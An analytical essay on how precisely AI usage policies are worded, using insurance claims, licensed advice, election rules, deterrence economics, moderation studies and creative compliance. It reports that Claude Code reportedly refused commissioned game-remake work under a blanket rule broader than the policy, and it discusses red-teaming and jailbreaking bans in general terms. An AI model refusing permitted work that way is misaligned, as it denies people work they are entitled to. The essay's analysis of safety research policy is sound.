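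Under the new rules for machinery, when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. This second requirement is precise enough that an inspector can test it by unplugging a cable.

The exclusion for household devices works less well because it covers them only where "the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience". A robot vacuum cleaner is on the list of high-risk equipment because it moves through rooms where people may be present, and somebody could trip over it and break a hip. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't apply, so a person who lets Claude steer the vacuum cleaner needs a qualified supervisor who can observe it. Anthropic almost certainly didn't want that. "Worst likely outcome" would have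 worked better, even though it is vaguer.

### A claim paid in part

An invented case shows how the eleven areas, the exclusions and the test for favorable decisions work together. A pipe bursts and ruins a woman's kitchen floor, and she claims $8,000. Her insurer has Claude study the file and the photographs. Claude recommends paying $5,000 because part of the floor seems to have rotted before the pipe burst.

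Insurance is one of the eleven areas, and Anthropic lists "determining the outcome of a claim" among the acts included. The requirements therefore apply unless the insurer can use one of two exclusions. The first covers internal analysis that is not the final recommendation. It would have applied if Claude had only summarized the file for an adjuster who then set the figure herself. The second covers the use of a fixed formula "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual". The insurer could rely on this exclusion if the insurance contract took off 10% for each year of the floor's age and Claude only did the arithmetic.

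Here, however, Claude judged the cause of the damage from photographs. The insurer might reply that Claude judged a floor, not an individual. The wording gives that argument some support, but a reviewer would probably reject it because the judgment cost one woman $3,000.

The last exemption the insurer could use is for favorable recommendations. A customer can act on a recommendation without human review if it is "wholly favorable to the individual" and is one of four kinds, which include paying an insurance claim. Anthropic says a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favorable, so a qualified person has to review the $5,000 before the insurer acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in assessing claims, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the figure. The insurer also has to tell the claimant clearly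 that it used AI, although it doesn't have to name Claude.

The sentence on partial approvals is one of the best in the policy. Two people applying it independently would very likely reach the same answer, whereas without it insurers would have argued that $5,000 is favorable because it is better than nothing. The sentence also fits the apparent reason for the exemption, which is that a mistaken full payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken reduction costs the claimant.

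A few doubts remain. Suppose that Claude found nothing wrong with the floor and recommended paying the full claim minus the $500 deductible that applies to every claimant. The woman would receive everything she was owed, but less than she asked for. Anthropic doesn't specify whether "the full amount" means the amount requested or the amount owed. Half a sentence would settle the question, which would come up on a large share of ordinary claims.

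"Meaningfully" is harder to fix. The qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, and an adjuster who approves 200 of them an hour has 18 seconds for each. Few people would call that meaningful, but Anthropic sets no minimum time. If it required five minutes, for example, an adjuster could comply by leaving the file open without reading it. A standard is reasonable here because the right amount of attention depends on the claim.

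Anthropic has also left some doubt about disclosure. Its exemption for wholly favorable decisions removes only the human review, and its disclosure requirement has no such exemption, so the safer reading is that an insurer must always tell claimants about the AI. But Anthropic adds that "additional legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which an insurer could take to mean that telling a successful claimant is required only if the law requires it.

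Only four kinds of decision count as favorable, and approving a loan is not one of them. A bank therefore needs a reviewer even when it gives an applicant everything she asked for. Anthropic gives no reason for this, but an approved loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it.

### Advice that requires a licence

In the version of its policies that took effect on October 29, 2025, OpenAI prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The clause appeared in a long list of forbidden uses, between gambling and unsolicited safety testing.

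Many people understood the revision to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that viral posts announced a new ban and that OpenAI's executives corrected them, saying that the model's behavior had not changed and that it could still give general medical and legal information. Journalists who tried ChatGPT found that it would still draft legal documents. OpenAI said the revision consolidated its existing limits.

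The clause was easy to misread because "provision" is a noun without a subject, so the provider of the advice could be a lawyer, a startup with a legal app or ChatGPT itself. People who had only used the chatbot would naturally think of the chatbot. They mistook a clause about what users may do for an announcement about how the model would behave, and most policies have no wording to prevent that confusion.

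OpenAI's changelog suggests that the clause lost its context in October 2025, when the company moved to a universal set of policies for all its products. The company had revised its policies in January 2024 to include "more service-specific guidance". A ban on providing professional advice is fairly clear in a list for developers who build legal and medical apps, but it could alarm a ChatGPT user who just wants to ask about a rash.

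Practice Source, a blog for specialists, welcomed the clause as a "clearer rule" and joked that it left lazy lawyers who use ChatGPT in a quandary. But a lawyer is a licensed professional, so her involvement is what the clause requires. She has a problem only if she passes on ChatGPT's advice without reading it, because her involvement might then not be "appropriate". The blog and the worried patients thus read the clause in two different ways, and neither reading was the one OpenAI said it intended.

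In the November 2026 version, OpenAI instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of the kind that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The new opening makes clear that the clause applies to people who build or offer tools, so it doesn't cover a woman who asks ChatGPT about her own rash or a man who forwards ChatGPT's answer to his brother. OpenAI also added a sentence that forbids users to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A reviewer can check compliance with that rule by reading what the product tells its customers.

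The revision did much less for developers, who are now its only audience. They still have to work out what "tailored" and "appropriate" mean and which advice requires a licence, and OpenAI has removed the two examples, legal and medical advice. A housing charity, for example, might build a chatbot for tenants. The chatbot's advice would be general if it explained that landlords must give 30 days' notice, but tailored if it told a tenant that her notice was invalid because she got only 20 days. Whether the tailored advice also requires a licence depends on how local law defines the practice of law, and the charity may need a lawyer to find out. OpenAI's summary of its November changes would not have alerted the charity either, because OpenAI does not mention the clause there, unless the phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" covers it.

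Anthropic's policy makes this case easier to decide. It exempts "explaining what a law says" without applying it to somebody's circumstances, which covers the first answer. The second counts as legal advice whether or not the law requires a licence to give it, so a qualified person must review it before the tenant gets it. Anthropic's test is more precise than OpenAI's because the charity can apply it by looking at the chatbot's answer. It also covers more advice, so the charity gains certainty but has more answers to review.

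However, Anthropic's policy still has the problem that OpenAI fixed. Its entry on medical advice includes interpreting "an individual's symptoms or test results", and everyone who types into Claude is a "user" who has to meet the requirements. Taken literally, the policy would require a man who asks Claude about his own cough to have a clinician review the reply before he reads it. Anthropic surely doesn't mean this, since it requires the review before a recommendation is "delivered as advice to an individual", which suggests that the user and the individual are different people. But OpenAI's experience shows how easily a rumor can start, and adding "other than yourself" would prevent one.

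### From campaigning to deception

Anthropic has revised its rules on political content in every version of its policy, gradually shifting their focus from the subject itself to deception and disruption. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) stated that the company prohibited the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. In 2025, Neowin reported, the company replaced its blanket bans on political content with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, after users complained that the old rules got in the way of legitimate research and writing. It kept a ban on one technique, which Rijo quotes as "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic dropped this ban too in its 2026 policy, and the remaining rules mostly cover deception, intimidation and the disruption of elections.

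A city council candidate with a list of 5,000 supporters might want Claude to write to the parents among them about schools and to the shop owners about parking. The 2025 text prohibited this because the letters depend on what she knows about each person, but the 2026 text allows it as long as the letters are truthful and it is clear who sent them.

The old ban was easier for reviewers to apply because they only had to notice a list of voters and their interests in the conversation. Now they have to judge whether a letter misleads anyone, which is sometimes difficult. If the candidate promises parents more spending and shop owners lower taxes, each letter may be accurate while the two together are misleading, and Claude may have written them in separate conversations. In Diver's terms, Anthropic gave up some transparency and accessibility for congruence. The revision made the policy less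 precise but was probably still an improvement, since sending different people different honest letters is an ordinary part of politics.

The old ban had merit, though, because targeting can do harm without any false statement. For example, a campaign could identify the people most afraid of crime and repeatedly send them true but terrifying stories. The old ban would have stopped this. Under the new text, a reviewer would have to rely on a more general clause against products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behavior, and then decide whether a true story can be manipulative.

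Removing the ban also changed the effect of a clause in another section. Anthropic forbids users to build profiles for sale without the consent of the people profiled, but only if the profiling is "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". While personalized targeting was prohibited, profiles made for targeting would have met that condition. Now that Anthropic permits it, a data broker could argue that profiles for honest campaigns are allowed. The section on surveillance may still stop the broker, because it bans tracking people's online activities without their consent. Anyone who revises a clause has to check which other clauses depend on it, including those that don't mention it.

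OpenAI has kept the approach that Anthropic abandoned, and bans "political campaigning" and lobbying outright. The council candidate therefore gets a quick and definite answer that she can't use ChatGPT for her letters. A volunteer who only wants it to correct the commas in a leaflet presumably can't use it either. The ban is over-inclusive, but it spares OpenAI from deciding which campaigns are honest, and a company might reasonably ban many harmless uses to avoid that job.

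### Length and precision

Anthropic's current policy is about 31,000 characters long, roughly two and a half times the length of OpenAI's, even counting the changelog at the end of OpenAI's page. Anthropic has 15 sections of universal bans, one more than in 2025, and writes most of the bans as full phrases with a verb and some conditions. OpenAI groups its bans under five headings and often states a ban in two or three words.

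The high-risk requirements make up about a third of Anthropic's text. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a single item, which forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists 12 areas, including insurance. Both policies require a human to review the claim for the kitchen floor, but OpenAI doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or to have the power to change the figure. OpenAI also makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favor, so an insurer that paid the full $8,000 automatically would seem to break OpenAI's policy and comply with Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy is more permissive here because some of its extra text covers what customers don't have to do.

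OpenAI revised this item in November 2026 as well. The previous version, according to Particle.news's summary, covered high-stakes decisions. The current one covers actions, which OpenAI says include "decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or "other consequential interests". The change helps with agents, since someone whose agent files benefit claims now knows that a submission counts. Otherwise it mostly widens the clause, and the phrases "other steps", "other consequential interests" and "areas such as" leave its outer limit as uncertain as before. OpenAI is far more exact when it forbids customers to train rival models on its outputs, so it is brief elsewhere by choice.

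Some of the length of Anthropic's usage policy adds no precision. When the company gathered its rules on deception into one section, it left its old ban on fake personas and accounts in the section on disinformation and added another, in slightly different words, to the new section. Only the older ban excludes parody and satire. A satirist who runs an account in the name of an imaginary senator now has to wonder whether Anthropic left the exclusion out of the new ban on purpose. She is probably safe, because the new ban covers only personas created "in order to mislead people".

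Clarifying a policy may change what companies do even when the provider has enforced the same rule all along. Cornelißen points out that once something is explicit in the policy, a customer or a firm's own legal department can hold the product team to it.

Google and Meta have found shorter solutions to two of the problems above. Google's December 2024 policy restricted automated decisions in areas such as insurance and employment only where they have a "material detrimental impact" on a person's rights and no human supervises them. The word "detrimental" covers much of what Anthropic covers in a whole passage on favorable decisions. But it doesn't settle whether a $5,000 payment on an $8,000 claim is detrimental, which is what an insurer would most want to know. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3.1 models forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, and mentions law, medicine and finance.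 Developers have to do the same legal research as they do under OpenAI's clause. Still, people practice a profession on behalf of others, so hardly anyone would read Meta's wording as a ban on asking about their own rash.

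## How wording affects what users do

A developer who can't tell whether a clause covers her product still has to decide whether to build it. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that vagueness can make people take too many risks as easily as it can make them cautious. They also published a journal article on the problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), and economists still start from their result.

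### Too much caution and too little

One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to the fields beside the track. The railroad earns more if it runs more trains or spends less on catching the sparks, but the farmers then lose more crops. Let x be the level of risk, B(x) the railroad's gain and L(x) the expected harm to the farmers. The best level for everyone together, x\*, is where a little more risk adds as much harm as gain, so B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). The railroad will stop at x\* if the law sets its limit there, the railroad knows this, and anyone over the limit pays for all the harm.

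Now suppose that the law asks only for "reasonable" care, and the railroad can't know where a court will draw the line. Let F(x) be the probability that the court finds risk level x unreasonable. The railroad then expects to earn B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x\* a little more risk changes its expected earnings at this rate:

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

The first term is positive because the railroad has some chance of escaping liability, so it ignores part of the extra harm and is tempted to take more risk. The second term has the opposite effect, because extra risk also makes the railroad more likely to have to pay for all the harm, including the harm that even a careful railroad would cause. Whether the railroad is too careless or too careful depends on which term is larger. Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which people are likely to be too careful even though the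 court errs equally often in both directions.

Closing an account works more like a fixed fine, since the user loses the same thing whether she was slightly or far over the line. Calfee and Craswell found that under a fixed fine K, people choose the right level of risk only if K = L′(x\*)/F′(x\*). The denominator is how fast the chance of punishment rises as conduct gets worse. That rate can be low even when the chance itself is high. Economists had traditionally advised lawmakers to raise penalties when offenders often escape, for example by doubling them if half get away. Calfee and Craswell showed that under an uncertain standard this advice holds only in special cases. Where people are already too careful, the penalty may need to be smaller than the harm.

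### A developer with three products

In this invented example, a developer can build one of three products on a provider's model. A cautious product is worth 60 to her, a borderline one 100, and a forbidden one 130. The provider intends to allow the first two. She values her account at 200, so she subtracts 200 times the chance of a ban from each product's value.

| How the provider enforces the clause | Cautious | Borderline | Forbidden | She builds |
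|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact clause, no mistakes | 60 (chance of a ban: 0) | 100 (0) | −70 (1) | Borderline |
| Vague clause, reviewers catch most bad products but also some good ones | 56 (0.02) | 40 (0.3) | −50 (0.9) | Cautious |
| Vague clause, reviewers can hardly tell the products apart | 40 (0.1) | 60 (0.2) | 80 (0.25) | Forbidden |

The second provider loses a useful product that it wanted to allow. It could get that product back by making the punishment lighter, without rewriting the clause. If the developer lost 100 from a ban, perhaps because it lasted only a month, the three products would be worth 58, 70 and 40, and she would build the borderline one.

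The third provider can't get her to build the borderline product by changing the penalty. She builds the forbidden product until a ban costs about 467, then switches to the cautious one, and above 600 she builds nothing. If this provider still caught only a quarter of forbidden products but never banned anyone for a permitted one, the cautious product would be worth 60 to her, the borderline one 100 and the forbidden one 80, so she would build the borderline one. The mistaken bans were pushing her toward the forbidden product by making permitted products almost as risky.

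She might even welcome a stricter clause if it were clear. An exact clause prohibiting the borderline product would leave her with 60, compared with 56 under the second provider's vague clause. Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

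The example assumes that the developer knows the odds and cares only about the average result. But providers don't publish the chance that they will ban a given product. And a startup that depends on one provider can't average its losses over many accounts, so it will probably be more cautious than the developer in the example.

### A speed limit without a number

Drivers in Montana also had to guess at such odds. According to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the state had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until a national limit of 55 miles an hour took effect in 1974, and returned to it in 1995. The statute required drivers to consider the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

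In March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles as he drove his new Camaro at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and nearly empty, but it was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. The officer ticketed Stanko because he thought 85 was too fast, but at trial he offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the case reached the state's highest court, the Attorney General couldn't name one either. A judge asked how fast someone could drive a new car on a clear day, on a dry road in light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The Attorney General replied that it depended on the place and, ultimately, on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, and none had guidelines on the exact speed that broke the law.

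In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. American courts void a criminal law for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The US Supreme Court has called the need for guidance the more important of the two. The Montana court found that the speed law failed on both grounds. It objected, as Diver had to lists of this kind, that the statute didn't specify how much weight each factor should get. Working out a safe speed for a curve requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign.

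Chief Justice Turnage dissented, arguing that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. That overstates the evidence, since the national speed limit gave them a number for about half of that time. Justice Regnier's dissent, which Justice Gray joined, is more persuasive. The road had frost heaves, sharp curves and places where farm vehicles might pull out, and the officer had testified that at 85 mph Stanko could not have stopped for an obstacle beyond the crest of a hill. Regnier thought the law clearly covered this case, even if it might be unclear about other roads. Many usage policy clauses are similar in that everyone can recognize the worst violations, and a person who commits one has little reason to complain that the clause is vague about borderline cases.

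The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. Montana's revised statute, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night on ordinary highways, but it still requires drivers to slow down to whatever speed is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. An AI provider could likewise set an exact outer limit and require users to take reasonable care within it.

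The constitutional doctrine applies to governments, so a company's usage policy doesn't have to satisfy it. The opinion also has no data on how fast people drove. But the judge's question can be adapted into a quick test for a draft clause. The drafter describes a careful user in good conditions and asks the enforcement team how far that user can go without violating the clause. Anthropic's staff could answer immediately for the age limit of 18. If asked how long an adjuster must look at a claim to "meaningfully review" it, they would probably have to say that it depends, as the Attorney General did.

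### Detailed instructions and posted rules

Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith tested wording more directly in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018). They asked people to edit a document and varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether they appealed to good faith, and whether anyone monitored the work. Participants could edit in different ways and to different degrees, which let the researchers measure compliance separately from the quality of the work. Detailed instructions led to better performance than general ones.

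The researchers tied this result to tasks in which people need information and guidance, as editors do. A company trying to arrange proper human review of insurance claims has much the same need, so a detailed policy should help it. Someone who wants to write phishing emails already knows that the provider disapproves, and a longer definition of phishing won't change their mind.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports a larger experiment on whether people behave better when they see the rules at all. Matias worked with the volunteer moderators of a Reddit science forum that had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, his software posted the forum's rules at the top of some discussions and not others. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. The moderators changed the site's code so that they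 couldn't see which discussions displayed the rules.

Posting the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by 8 percentage points on average. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%, despite fears that strict rules would scare them away. Moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments in the previous month. If that was the starting rate, discussions that would have drawn 100 such comments, 48 of them acceptable, would instead draw 170, about 95 of them acceptable. Moderators would have to remove about 75 comments instead of 52. Clear rules can therefore improve compliance and still create more work for the people who enforce them. A provider should consider this before promising that a clearer policy will reduce the number of bans.

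Matias could observe only people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the rules changed individuals' behavior or attracted different people. He also compared posted rules with no posted rules, rather than exact wording with vague wording. The experiment supports telling people the rules just before they act, whatever form the rules take.

Displaying a message doesn't always work, though. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven kinds of message as they entered a simulated social media feed. These included reminders of what other people do or approve of, and appeals to empathy or to the reader's reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. One possible reason for the difference is that these were general appeals, while the forum's newcomers read specific rules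 that moderators would enforce on the comment they were writing.

### Explanations after a removal

Many people learn a rule only after breaking it. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts to see what happened after moderators explained a removal. The explanations often taught users the community's norms, and users who received them were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is useful for AI providers because they could not realistically write each one by hand.

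The study was observational. Moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have chosen people who seemed willing to learn. The researchers used statistical models to account for other differences, but such models can't rule out this possibility.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a companion survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after they had lost a post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. The survey linked community guidelines and helpful feedback to a stronger sense of fairness and more willingness to post again. These outcomes differ from compliance, since a user may think a provider was fair and still break the policy later, or resent a correct decision and still try to avoid another one.

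### Users who meet a refusal first

Some of this evidence is weaker for AI users because it comes from Reddit, where comments are public. Posted rules may work there partly because people want to fit in. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that an explanation addressed to one person changed how onlookers behaved. A conversation with a chatbot has no onlookers, so users don't learn from other people's refusals and aren't embarrassed by their own.

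The informational part of the effect should carry over better. Someone who has never opened the usage policy can still read a sentence of it when the model refuses a request. Like the rules above a Reddit discussion, that sentence appears at the right moment, and it can address the user's specific request. But users learn the policy from a refusal only if the model refuses for the reasons in the policy.

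A dispute over games in the fall of 2026 shows how much a tool's behavior can differ from the wording of its policy. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported developers' complaints that Anthropic's programming tool was blocking even work that clients had commissioned. One description of the block was "a blanket category rule against 'games'". Anthropic confirmed the limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The nearest clause in its usage policy forbids infringing a third party's intellectual property. A studio that hires a programmer to remake its own old game infringes nobody's rights, so a programmer who had studied the policy would have predicted the tool's behavior less accurately than one who had tried it.

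For people who only use the chat window, the precision of the published text therefore matters mostly because it affects reviewers and classifiers. The deterrence model doesn't fit these users well either. A refusal takes only a few seconds of their time, so it gives them little reason to avoid borderline requests. They may rephrase and try again, or wrongly conclude that the whole subject is off limits.

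Developers are closer to the people in Calfee and Craswell's model, because they have more to lose and can compare products before they build one. How the provider introduces a penalty matters to them. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, its guide for developers using GPT-5, describes a classifier that sorts requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

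A warning like this makes an honest mistake much less damaging, since the developer can change the product before losing the account. The second provider in the invented example could use one to win back the borderline product. A warning helps less when the developer can't tell which requests caused the problem. Developers are also responsible for what their customers do, so a company with a harmless product may get the email because a few customers have misused it.

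### Researchers who test for safety

Vague terms can also deter people whose work would benefit everyone else. Red teaming, for example, means attacking a system to find its flaws. To find out whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, a researcher has to ask it, and most usage policies prohibit asking. A provider can respond to a breach by closing the researcher's account or taking legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that fear of either was discouraging good-faith research.

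The paper asked providers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a provider would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed the accepted rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbor would protect these researchers' accounts. For example, a university could vouch for a researcher in advance, so that the provider would not be the only one deciding who may test its models.

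The incentives here are worse than in the railroad case, where the railroad keeps the gains from risky behavior and the farmers bear the harm. A safety researcher risks a ban for work that mostly benefits the public, and she may need the same account for all her other work. Even a small chance of losing it can make her drop a study that is worth far more to others than to her. A criminal who uses stolen payment details and expects to lose his account anyway has much less to fear, so a vague clause may deter the researcher more than the person it was meant for. It is hard to know how much research providers have lost this way, because people rarely publish records of studies they decided against. The paper drew largely on its authors' own experience.

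Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put such a general promise into its current usage policy. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its exception for authorized security research is in the section on breaking into computer systems, so it doesn't clearly apply to the jailbreaking ban in another section. The jailbreaking clause is at least precise in requiring researchers to ask first. But this gives the company a say in who examines its product, and researchers' independence was much of what the safe harbor was supposed to protect.

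OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. Suppose a university team asks ChatGPT 500 plainly worded questions about depression and counts the dangerous answers. The team hasn't tricked the model, but OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" separately, which suggests that the testing ban covers more than tricking the model. Elsewhere, OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", which normally includes counting bad answers to a fixed set of questions. However, that permission appears in the section on training other models and applies only "within these boundaries", so it may mean only that evaluating a model doesn't count as training a competitor.

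It is also unclear who must solicit the test. If a hospital hires a consultant to test its new ChatGPT-based assistant before patients use it, the hospital has asked for the test but OpenAI has not. The clause could even refer to people who use ChatGPT to probe someone else's system without being asked, although OpenAI's ban on breaching other people's systems already covers the worst cases.

OpenAI probably doesn't want to stop the hospital. It could make this clear with one exclusion, either for tests that use ordinary questions and don't try to defeat safeguards, or for tests of a customer's own product. It rewrote several other parts of the policy in an update published in October 2026 and effective in November, but left these three words unchanged.

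### Tools built on Claude subscriptions

Another group of developers was too bold. Anthropic sells access to Claude mainly through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly price, and through a programming interface, which charges developers for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. For heavy use, a subscription can be far cheaper. Some developers let subscribers log in to other companies' tools with their Claude accounts, which let those tools use Claude at the subscription price.

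In February 2026 Anthropic updated the Claude Code documentation to state that using a subscriber's login credentials "in any other product, tool, or service" would violate its terms, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* by Engineer's Codex. Abyzov pointed out in *Anthropic Just Banned OAuth Token Usage in Third-Party Tools* that this included the Agent SDK, Anthropic's own kit for building agents. Developers protested, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing.

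Both Anthropic and the developers had a point. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline of the dispute, quotes Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar as saying that the terms prohibited third-party tools that ran on Claude subscriptions. If so, the new text only made an existing prohibition explicit. But the developers had inferred what was allowed from what worked. When a provider accepts a login every day, it is easy to assume that using it is permitted, especially when other people's tools use it too.

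This fits an often forgotten part of Calfee and Craswell's result, that unclear rules can also make people comply less. The developers' savings were large and certain, and the chance of punishment must have looked small and about the same for everyone. Safety researchers also faced unclear terms, but they had little to gain personally and could lose their accounts. The dispute doesn't prove the model right, since nobody measured how likely the developers thought punishment was, but it makes it hard to argue that vague terms always lead to caution.

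The clarification was precise, but it came after the developers had done their work. A developer who reads a clear rule before building a tool can easily choose the paid interface, instead of learning later that she has wasted several months. A provider that sees customers relying on a doubtful reading of its policy therefore has a reason to clarify it early, even if it isn't ready to enforce anything.

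Other companies handled the same problem differently. According to the timeline, Google restricted some subscribers' accounts without warning in February because they had used their logins through OpenClaw, an AI agent. Around the same time, OpenAI partnered with three coding tools, OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode, so that its subscribers could use them. OpenAI removed the doubt by permitting the practice, but a provider can do this only if it is willing to pay for the extra use.

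The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reported that, from April 5, subscribers who wanted to keep using these tools would have to buy extra usage or pay through the API. Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, but this did not help developers whose tools had depended on the lower price.

By November Anthropic had written the restriction into its usage policy, which prohibits services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions". This rule is easy to check, but it only roughly matches the problem The Decoder described, which was heavy, continuous use at a flat price. It stops someone who would use another company's editor for ten minutes a day but doesn't restrict a subscriber who keeps Claude Code running all night.

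Anthropic relies on a standard for the second person. Its *Legal and compliance* page says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK. A programmer who has six agents working on her own projects while she sleeps is an individual, but whether her usage is ordinary depends on what other subscribers do. Anthropic can see that and she can't, and the answer may change as more subscribers leave their agents on overnight.

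## Gaming of exact wording, and how much detail to publish

Exact wording also shows people how to get around a rule. British employers once paid no national insurance, a payroll tax, on bonuses in shares, so financial firms gave large bonuses in shares that staff could turn into cash at once. When the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to giving bonuses in fine wine. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

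Doreen McBarnet interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about such schemes, partly in joint research with Christopher Whelan. Companies searched legal texts for gaps, exemptions they could barely qualify for, and definitions they could narrowly avoid meeting. McBarnet found that exact laws suited this purpose especially well, because a lawyer could use the definition as a recipe, though regulators often worry that people will exploit vague laws. The practice takes money or expertise, so a large company can do it more easily than a student. It also makes the consequences of failure milder. A tax scheme can lose in court without anyone calling it fraud, because the taxpayer at least claimed to be applying the law. Similarly, an AI provider will probably respond more gently to a developer who can point to the sentence she relied on.

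### The orphan subsidiary

British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts, so that investors could see the whole group's finances. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

McBarnet describes how companies got around both tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that A wants to borrow £100 million for a risky takeover without showing the debt. It sets up B, keeps the 50 ordinary shares and gives its bank the 50 preference shares. A and the bank each appoint three directors, but A's directors have two votes each and the bank's have one. B is not A's subsidiary, because A owns exactly half of the capital and chooses exactly half of the board, but A can still outvote the bank six to three. B borrows the £100 million, and the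 debt never appears in A's group accounts. McBarnet and Whelan call B an "orphan subsidiary". Well-known British companies routinely used such devices in the 1980s.

The authorities had helped to cause this. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won convictions against directors who had included in their group's accounts a company that they said they controlled in practice but had not fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Companies later cited the case and the statement to argue that the law required them to leave out their orphan subsidiaries.

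Parliament switched to something closer to a standard in 1989. The new definition depended on whether the parent had a "participating interest" in the other business and really controlled it, and legislators chose not to explain further. Companies responded with joint ventures owned equally by two partners. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, so the venture stayed out of both sets of accounts. The standard did not stop creative compliance, but it made the claim easier to attack, because an investigator can examine who actually ran a joint venture. Nobody could dispute a company's claim that it owned no more than half the shares when it held 50 out of 100.

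### What accountants did in experiments

American accounting rules long treated a lease much like a purchase, with a debt on the company's books, if it lasted at least 75% of the equipment's useful life. The test under international rules was whether the lease covered "the major part" of that life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its books under the American rule could negotiate a lease for 74% of the useful life.

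Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested this kind of difference in two experiments with chief financial officers. The officers were less likely to stretch the accounts in their company's favor when the standard was less precise. They also agreed with one another more, contrary to what Diver's account of vague words would predict. The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. A strong committee made officers less likely to stretch the accounts under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

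An earlier study makes it harder to conclude that vagueness keeps people honest. In two experiments with tax practitioners, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) replaced a vague threshold for disclosure with a stricter, numerical one. A vague threshold might be a "realistic" chance that a tax position would survive a challenge, and a numerical one might be a one-in-three chance. With the vague threshold, practitioners stretched the wording to justify an aggressive position. They couldn't do that with the number, so they judged the supporting evidence more generously and reported just as aggressively as before.

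The number failed because practitioners had to estimate the quantity it applied to. The 75% line for leases is weak for a different reason, which is that the parties can change the length of a lease as easily as anybody can measure it. An exact rule works better when the fact it depends on is easy to check and hard to change. For example, Anthropic requires machinery to stop when it loses its connection, and a manufacturer can hardly meet that requirement without building equipment that stops.

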